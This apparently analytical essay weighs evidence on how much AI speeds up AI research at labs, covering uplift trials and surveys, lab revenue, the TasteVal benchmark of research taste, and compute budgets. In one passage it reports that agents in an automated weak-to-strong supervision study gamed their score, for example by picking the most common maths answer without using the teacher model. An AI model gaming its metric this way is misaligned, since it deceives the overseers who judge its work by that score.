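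METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. That makes the two groups about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast, respectively. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect, since both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR (2026) warned against relying on these numbers, which it believes are probably too low. The developers most enthusiastic about AI declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard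 to say how long any one task had taken.

So by late 2025 the tools had become good enough to undermine the experiment meant to measure them. That is some evidence of a real gain, but little evidence of how large it is. The second trial also ended before Mythos Preview existed, and it studied open-source maintainers, not people who train models, so its results can't contradict an uplift of 2 at Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

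Because experiments had run into difficulty, METR went back to surveying people, more carefully this time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and asked separately about speed and value. Speed means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value means how much more the person's work is worth because of it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of two days, which is a large gain in speed but adds little value if the display hardly matters to the project. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

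Of the two measures, value is much closer to researcher uplift. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 1.4 to 2 times gain in value would become a research speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR suspects that even the survey answers about value are too high. Its own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be over-represented.

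The distinction between speed and value also weakens Anthropic's poll. METR suspects that respondents to the company's surveys may have estimated how long their present tasks would take without AI, including many they would not have done without it. The June account of the March poll tried to exclude such extra work, but respondents may not have read the question that way.

METR (2026) also criticized the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative, and it recommended a larger sample and finer-grained answers. It also thought the company's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of the work.

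Records of actual work don't rely on memory, but they overstate the gain in the same way. One METR researcher examined seven colleagues' coding sessions from January 2026 and estimated that Claude Code had cut the time they needed by factors of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. METR (2026) treats these factors as a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower, because people hand over the tasks where AI helps most.

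### Customers' spending as evidence

A supporter of the overlap argument might instead point to revenue. Software firms pay Anthropic billions of dollars, which they would hardly do unless coding agents made their programmers much faster. The agents should then make a lab's own staff much faster too.

An employer's spending on a coding agent gives only a low minimum for the productivity gain. The agent costs somewhat under $1,500 a month for one of Anthropic's heaviest Enterprise coding users. If the programmer costs $15,000 a month in salary and overheads, the agent pays for itself by making her 10% more productive. The employer would be right to buy it whether it made her 1.1 times as productive or 3 times.

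Even the minimum holds only if buyers can tell whether the tool works. The developers in METR's first trial would have recommended it while it was slowing them down. In the 2026 survey, the typical respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is consistent with a large gain. METR regards the answer as weak evidence, partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit. Managers who compare what their teams finish before and after adopting agents can judge better, and METR recommends that labs survey them too.

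Usage-based revenue is also a problem because it grows with the quantity of output. Customers pay for every line of wordy code, and they pay for reruns of an experiment just as they do for new ones. Growth in this revenue resembles M, the raw rise in code, and needs the same discounts before anyone can read it as a rise in U.

Sales do speed up a lab's research in another way, even if customers misjudge the product. A firm that overestimates what Claude does for its programmers still pays its bill, and Anthropic can spend the profit on chips. With the exponents Kwa and Greenblatt use, doubling experiment compute speeds up research by 37%, compared with 21% for doubling useful code.

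## TasteVal and the skill of choosing experiments

If a lab's researchers learned twice as much from each experiment, its research would speed up as much as if it had doubled its experiment compute. Learning more from each experiment depends on research taste, which is the basis of the main objection to the overlap argument.

Software customers pay an agent to do work they have chosen and largely planned, so a lab could earn billions from a model that programs very well but has poor judgment about what is worth programming. As code gets cheaper to produce, the pace of the lab's research depends more on that judgment.

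The objection is hard to test because a model's results depend on both its coding skill and its judgment. A model that writes fast, correct code can get good results from poorly chosen experiments by running more of them, and a good idea looks bad if the code that tests it has a bug. Most benchmarks don't separate the two skills. Chan and colleagues point out that these benchmarks focus on software engineering and cover little of how researchers generate and rank ideas.

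### Separating judgment from code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures judgment by splitting each research project between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. The Coder writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. Every run uses the same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results should come from the Researcher. The Researcher may not write experiment code, and the Coder may not suggest what to try next. Two AI monitors check the messages in each direction.

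Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in models' training data, but they published an example that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An obvious first experiment is to give each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, which means repeating all the Zulu text four or five times. The Researcher then looks at the score for each language and decides what to change, perhaps repeating the Zulu less often or filtering out junk pages.

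An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI research, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Idle time doesn't count toward the 40 hours, so the Researcher can leave the chip idle while thinking.

To set a human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then attempted a task under the same limits as the models and with the same Coder, but without AI help in designing experiments. The baseline for each task is the best attempt among the roughly three experts who tried it. This is a demanding standard, because a model's result is the average of its six attempts. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026.

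Splitting the work doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, it performed about as well as when it gave instructions to a separate Coder.

### The compute multiplier

The main result for each model is its compute multiplier, which is the amount of computing the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the amount the model needs. The calculation uses the lower of their two final scores, since both reached it. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach that score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model takes all 40 hours and the expert takes 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

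Anthropic uses "compute multipliers" to mean discoveries that make it cheaper to train a model. Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier measures how efficiently a researcher uses compute to make discoveries. Because the experiments run one after another on one chip, a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time, but not that a lab could get the same result as quickly with half as many chips.

The table gives some of the results. Final scores are on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

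| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 did best, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's, counting pay, model use and chip time. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

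### Why the two trends differ

Each extra hour of experiments improves the result less than the one before. Suppose the expert scores 0.81 after 10 hours, 0.90 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores 11% higher at every point reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2 and its final score is 1.11. A model that scores 23% higher reaches 1.00 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4 and its final score is 1.23. The second model's multiplier is twice the first's, but its final score is only about a tenth higher.

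Weak models are on the steep early part of the expert's curve, where a big improvement in score saves little time. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold while the final score tripled. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose by a factor of only 1.6. Some of the acceleration therefore probably comes from models reaching the flat part of the curve, not from judgment improving faster. Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's analyses fits this explanation. When they cut every attempt short, which removes the flat part, the multiplier's recent doubling time got longer and the final score's doubling time got shorter.

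A lab gets the full benefit of the multiplier when it wants to match a known result with less compute. If it will use all its chips anyway to get the best possible result, its gain is closer to the rise in final score, which for Opus 5.5 was 14% over the expert.

The formula Kwa and Greenblatt use for research speed can also be applied to this multiplier. If AI chose every experiment at a lab, 2.3 times as efficiently as the lab's researchers, the lab's experiment compute would go 2.3 times as far and its research would run about 45% faster. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, enough to speed up research about 3.5 times. By comparison, labs triple their compute each year by buying chips, which speeds up research about 1.6 times. Small changes in assumptions about taste can therefore have a large effect on forecasts.

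### Quick feedback and a clean score

Progress is easier on TasteVal's tasks than on most of a lab's research. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes with little random variation, and every task fits on one chip. Researchers at a lab often have to invent their own measure of progress and then find out whether it is any good. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this by hiding the scoring method and the scores on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by more than half. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted these harder versions, which would presumably have slowed them too.

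The strongest experts were better than the models at judging which results to trust. They began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to test several changes in one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. It found no components that were absent from published work, and there were none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Most of the stronger submissions combined existing techniques. The experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not reward invention, or 40 hours may be too short for it.

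TasteVal also assigns the Researcher its problem. Jaffe and Sherburn include choosing problems in their definition of research taste, and acknowledge that they don't measure that part.

The omission matters when Jaffe and Sherburn apply their result to the AI Futures Project's model, in which research taste strongly affects how fast AI develops after it has taken over coding. In that model, taste alone can drive a self-sustaining rise, in which better taste speeds up AI progress, progress produces AI with better taste, and each doubling takes less time than the last. With parameters from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, this happened in 51% of simulations. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their own estimate, in which taste improves faster, it happened in 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

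They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the trend since December 2025 will continue and that skill at choosing problems will improve as fast as skill at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues also supported the design of the benchmark.

In an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, TasteVal's trend makes progress self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions if AI directs every experiment and the lab spends no research money on people. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress is self-sustaining only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, it is not self-sustaining under any of them.

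### Anthropic's detour test

Anthropic tested Claude models' judgment on 129 of its own researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. In each session, a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, had gone in an unhelpful direction before recovering. Anthropic showed the models the session up to the point where the researcher went off course and asked each one for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

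Opus 4.5, the best model available in November 2025, had the better suggestion 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had it 64% of the time. The test uses real decisions from a lab's research, which makes it more realistic than a benchmark. Every model was tested on the same decisions, so the improvement between models is meaningful.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one of these two sets, more than about two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be mistakes for Mythos Preview to beat them at least half the time.

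A model could still be useful as a second opinion, since researchers most need a better idea when they are going wrong. But they would have to recognise when to take its advice, because they would be right to ignore most of it when their own plan is good.

### Nine agents and a supervision problem

Anthropic's other test gave agents a whole research project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

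Each method's score was the share of a performance gap that it closed. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% with only the teacher's help closes 15 of the 20 points, or three-quarters of the gap. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

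The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents cheated. On maths problems, for example, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model pick it without any help from the teacher. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries.

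The 97% result also depended on human judgment. People chose the problem and the measure of success, and they gave each agent a different starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without assigned directions quickly settled on similar ideas and closed less than 70% of the gap, a little under three times as much as the people had. Anthropic also picked a problem that was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success.

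The agents' best method carried over to new kinds of data, closing 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. That method had closed 78% of the gap in the original experiment, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted it poorly. Even so, a lab gains little from a discovery that works only on the small models where the agents found it.

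In August 2026, Anthropic released a follow-up in which Claude agents trained models to do better on public benchmarks of problems such as deception, so the agents again had a score to aim for. One method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, which shows that the methods don't always fail to transfer.

Anthropic concluded from the first experiment that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. An agent that can try hundreds of ideas may eventually find the one that an excellent researcher would have tried first. This works when each experiment takes little compute, as it did here, where training the strong model took less than two hours. It works much less well when a test occupies thousands of chips for a week. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at a smaller scale, with agents that could propose far more experiments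 than they could run because some evaluations took days of chip time.

### Inspiration and perspiration

Favaro and Clark reply to the objection by arguing that AI advances mostly through incremental scaling and fixing. They cite Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argue that the 99% is becoming automated. They think Claude can speed up research a great deal even without good taste. If people focus on the small fraction of the work that sets its direction, and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more work than before.

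Under Amdahl's law, if setting the direction is 5% of the work and agents do everything else instantly, a researcher gets 20 times as much done. If it is 25%, she gets only four times as much done, which is the gain Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026.

The incremental work that Favaro and Clark describe also requires taste. When something breaks at a larger scale, someone has to decide which possible cause to test first, and a wrong guess can waste a week of computing. Agents that produce more candidate fixes make that decision harder, because the lab still has the same number of chips to test them on.

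In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform when they have to make such decisions without a score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to find an answer and write its own paper, which the original researchers then reviewed. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

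The agents proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them.

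The main agents in that study ran on Opus 4.8, which came close to the best experts on TasteVal with a multiplier of 0.84. So the same model can look nearly expert at choosing experiments when it can track its progress with a score, but fail badly when it has to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

### Choosing the problem

Even Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents their research questions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) came closer to testing the choice of problem by giving six models recent papers on language models and asking for small experiments inspired by each one. Other agents then ran all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper that inspired them, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all four larger models first proposed the same check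 of the same argument.

The models also ranked their own proposals before seeing any results. Their top choice was the proposal the auditors valued most 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well, so the ranking added little. AI judges supplied all the labels, and no people attempted the task, so the study can't show whether a human researcher would have ranked the experiments better.

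Models' research preferences only partly match those of human researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with research that people later published. The agents often picked the same general directions but seldom the same concrete approaches, which suggests they are weaker at deciding how to pursue a question than at deciding which question to pursue. But a model that picks the directions a field is already taking may only be following current trends, not judging which directions will matter.

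No one has yet published a test in which an AI decides how to spend a large research budget and researchers later measure whether its choices led to good results. Kanke suggests a small-scale version, with human researchers spending the same budget for comparison. Labs' own practice offers little evidence either, since METR's assessment of four labs in early 2026 found no sign that any of them left its research agenda or budget to agents. Favaro and Clark could be right that taste is just another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, but there is no evidence yet that this is true of choosing problems.

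### Whether coding customers pay for taste

Taste could improve along with the coding skill that customers buy, which would make the objection much weaker. TasteVal gives this some support. Jaffe and Sherburn think the labs may not yet be training directly for taste in choosing experiments, and that the improvement may be a by-product of general progress in the models. If so, models went from a small fraction of expert efficiency to more than twice expert efficiency without any special investment.

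Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, found that the two skills are only partly connected. They collected records of agents attempting software and AI research tasks and looked for forks, points where one attempt took a direction that worked and another took one that didn't. They showed 14 models the work up to each fork and asked which of two directions to take. A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7%.

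Among the 11 models with usable results, scores on these forks correlated at 0.63 with scores on a standard coding benchmark, so coding skill explained about 40% of the differences between models. On the software forks alone, the correlation was only 0.37. The four best coding models were within 4 points on the coding benchmark but more than 10 points apart on the forks. Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, but two models that look almost equal to a customer could differ considerably in judgment.

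More reasoning helped in only one of the two studies. Pan and colleagues found that letting a model reason longer about a fork did not make it more accurate, probably because the deciding evidence only appeared later. In TasteVal, Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. There the model could use the extra reasoning to plan, search the literature and interpret results as they came in. A lab can apparently improve a model's taste somewhat by using more computing power for reasoning, though this leaves less for experiments.

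Pan and colleagues also trained a small open model to choose well at decision points in software tasks. Its accuracy on tasks it had never seen rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When it advised a coding agent, the agent's success rate on 41 tasks rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. The advice covered decision points that Pan and colleagues had found in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so an agent facing a new task would probably gain less.

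That result makes taste harder to separate from the skill that customers buy. An agent that chooses better directions finishes more software tasks, so customers would pay for the improvement and a lab would have a commercial reason to train for it. But the improvement was in choosing between ways to fix or build software. Pan and colleagues didn't test whether training on software forks helps with research forks, such as choosing which explanation of a failed training run to test first.

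Foster and colleagues, at Meta, the University of Oxford and University College London, built a system specifically to predict which candidate experiments are most promising before an agent runs them, a skill that few software customers need. Adding it raised the agent's average score on a benchmark of AI research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, a gain of about 4%. A version that also ran small pilot experiments raised the score to 0.729, about 7% above the original.

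A lab can pay for this kind of work with profit from coding, so it doesn't need customers to buy it. It does need examples of research decisions and how they turned out, which are rare in customers' sessions but which its own researchers produce every day. Anthropic built its detour test from its own researchers' sessions, and Pan and colleagues' method shows how a lab could turn similar records into training data. If research judgment has to be learned from these records, income from coding would help pay for the training, but a lab with advertising income and enough researchers could do it just as well.

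## How long software customers alone could pay for more computing power

Coding revenue speeds up a lab's research only if some is left after the lab has served the customers who paid it. The lab spends the revenue on chips, which it uses either to answer customers' requests or to run experiments. How much research software customers alone can fund therefore depends on how the lab divides its chips and how much more those customers could spend.

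*Frontier AI's Economic Engine*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic giving two reasons for the company's focus on coding. He said coding would help Anthropic's own research soonest, and that it was a huge market of early adopters whose money could keep the research going.

### What remains after serving customers

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. R&D World, which published Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026), charted this above the ongoing research spending of Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same months. Operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, 57% of which went to research and development.

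Costs other than research, including serving customers, sales and administration, were about $7.2 billion, or 44 cents for each dollar of revenue. If the research figure includes none of the cost of serving customers, at least 55 cents of each dollar was available for research. In that case, at least for those six months, the lab did not have to spend nearly all its extra income on the chips needed to earn it.

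Anthropic's customers also paid for almost all of its research. Revenue covered 96% of the company's operating costs in the first half and 97% in the third quarter, while OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its spending. Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by the end of June, and it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had apparently used less than a tenth of their money.

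Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, from 48% in the second quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), an item on a Chinese technology news site. About $5 billion of this was for short-term computing, which costs much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by about $4.4 billion, so about 81 cents of each additional dollar of revenue went to computing.

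The 81 cents pays for experiments as well as for serving customers. In early 2025 Anthropic's computing costs were 251% of its revenue, far more than answering customers' requests could plausibly have cost. Some of the summer's increase may therefore have come from a decision to do more research. Nolan reported that the company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15%.

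### Customers and researchers compete for chips

A lab can't buy more chips the moment its sales rise. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the industry was buying too little computing power to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were making capital investments of nearly $700 billion a year. Until new capacity arrives, any chip that serves an extra customer has to be taken from another use.

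Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, with 40,000 serving customers and 60,000 running experiments. Customer demand rises by half, and the lab moves 20,000 chips from experiments to meet it, which cuts experiment compute by a third. With the exponent of 0.45 that Kwa and Greenblatt use, research slows by about 17%, and researchers would have to get 39% more done to make up for it. A year later, the lab may have used the extra revenue to buy more chips than it moved, but in the meantime higher sales have slowed its research.

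The lab can also protect its research by turning customers away. Buntz writes that Anthropic and its rivals tightened their usage limits in 2026. According to MBI Deep Dives, chip time spent on internal research is time the lab doesn't sell, so the research has to be worth more than the lost sales.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes using this competition to slow AI development. Labs would disclose how they use their computing power, then move some of it from improving their models to customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a lab cuts the share of its computing power spent on making models more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. By the same formula, that cut would slow the lab's research by about 42% even if its researchers worked as fast as before. Larsen and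 Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

Their percentages are illustrations, and labs have published little about the real ones. Anthropic has started to change this with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which lists the allocation of computing power as one of three measures that the company wants the public to have. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel describe labs moving chips from customers to training as AI comes closer to improving itself, which is the opposite of the shift that Larsen and Dean want.

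A lab can also use a model for research well before earning much from it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. In early June 2026, Anthropic was still offering the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations it had chosen to work on software security. Members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. Its own research staff had been using Mythos Preview since at least March.

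The reason for the restriction is disputed. MBI Deep Dives mentions "all sorts of hypotheses", and a shortage of chips would be as good a business reason as security. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos at a lower cost than outsiders. In the newsletter's hypothetical example, a research agent uses 50 million tokens to produce one insight. At Mythos prices, that would cost a member between $1,250 and $6,250, depending on how many of the tokens were output. Anthropic would pay only to run the chips, and would give up whatever it could have earned by selling their time.

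### Commitments to buy more

Anthropic's plans require much more revenue than it has now. By November it had committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) noted that such totals exclude a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell Claude.

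Anthropic's payments for the computing it has already ordered average a little over $100 billion a year through the end of 2030. Its current computing bill is close to $40 billion a year and has been growing fourfold annually, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If computing continues to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $180 billion a year to cover those payments. That is less than three times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so one more year of tripling revenue would be enough.

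As of the end of September, customers had contracted to pay only $13.8 billion, about 3% of the payments due by 2030. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss largely to computing costs, but this can't be right, because the operating loss was only $567 million. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of convertible notes.

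The commitments partly address the problem of expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace that capacity with cheaper long-term supply. At the end of September, before its stock market listing, it held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It could still pay its bills after one bad year for coding sales, but might not after several.

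### Why chips matter as well as researchers

If better agents could take the place of chips, a lab would need less revenue to keep speeding up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence for and against this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Yet he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

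The two statements are consistent if we distinguish the computing used to train a finished model from the computing used to work out how to train it. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 would have paid for 70 such runs. The research budget also covers salaries, but most of its computing probably goes to experiments rather than final training runs.

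Algorithmic progress can take a lot of computing power. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it does. Labs need computing power to test which practice tasks help.

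Small tests can also miss some improvements. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab with only enough computing power for the small run might discard it. Davidson still thinks such cases would hold back AI-driven research only slightly, based on his guess about how companies measure their algorithmic progress.

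More computing power may already explain much of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. METR's independent assessment of the company, published in November, attributed 80% of its acceleration over the past year to AI, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a lab whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips, because they need chips to test their ideas. Counting the extra chips reduces AI's share to less than half. If he is right, spending on chips has sped up Anthropic's research at least as much as its agents have.

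Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, or how easily one can replace the other, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so labs should have used far more computing per employee if the two replace each other easily, and only slightly more if labs need them in fixed proportions.

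The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labour was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. When the price of computing halves relative to wages, a lab with that elasticity uses six times as much computing per employee.

But useful experiments need more computing power as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a lab could run near the scale of its largest models instead of raw computing power. Frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive, and labs still spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

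Neither estimate is strong. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and staff counts that include people who don't do research. The frontier version is weaker still in one respect, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same in every year, and they say the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. But the first version also has a problem. If it had been right, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed its answer so much.

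At the lower estimate, an elasticity near zero, better coding agents stop helping a lab that depends on software customers once its researchers are waiting for chips, and only more money speeds up its research. At the higher estimate, 2.58, the lab could use agents to plan experiments well enough to need fewer of them. It would still need chips to run the agents, and in Whitfill and Wu's model the number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power is available to run them. The formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 assumes an elasticity of 1, between the two estimates.

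### Revenue that triples every year

The best evidence on how long revenue can keep growing is in Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (Epoch AI, 2026). They found that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold by August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year.

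A quantity that triples every year grows a thousandfold in a little over six years. The two labs' revenue is roughly a thousandth of the world economy, so if it kept tripling, it would match the size of today's economy in about six years. You and Bye call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. But it does show that within six years, either the growth of frontier AI slows or AI has dramatically reshaped the whole economy.

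Growth may already be slowing. The two labs' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and the next doubling took about four months, but the reports behind these figures are too imprecise to confirm a slowdown. Anthropic's run-rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $81 billion at the end of October, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 over a year.

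One explanation is that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that customers are now catching up. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. On this view, each new ability sets off a period of rapid adoption, after which growth slows. You and Bye suggest that the next such period might come, for example, from agents that can take on large projects or agents that automate office work outside coding. Only the first would let a lab keep growing without customers in other sectors.

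### The ceiling on software spending

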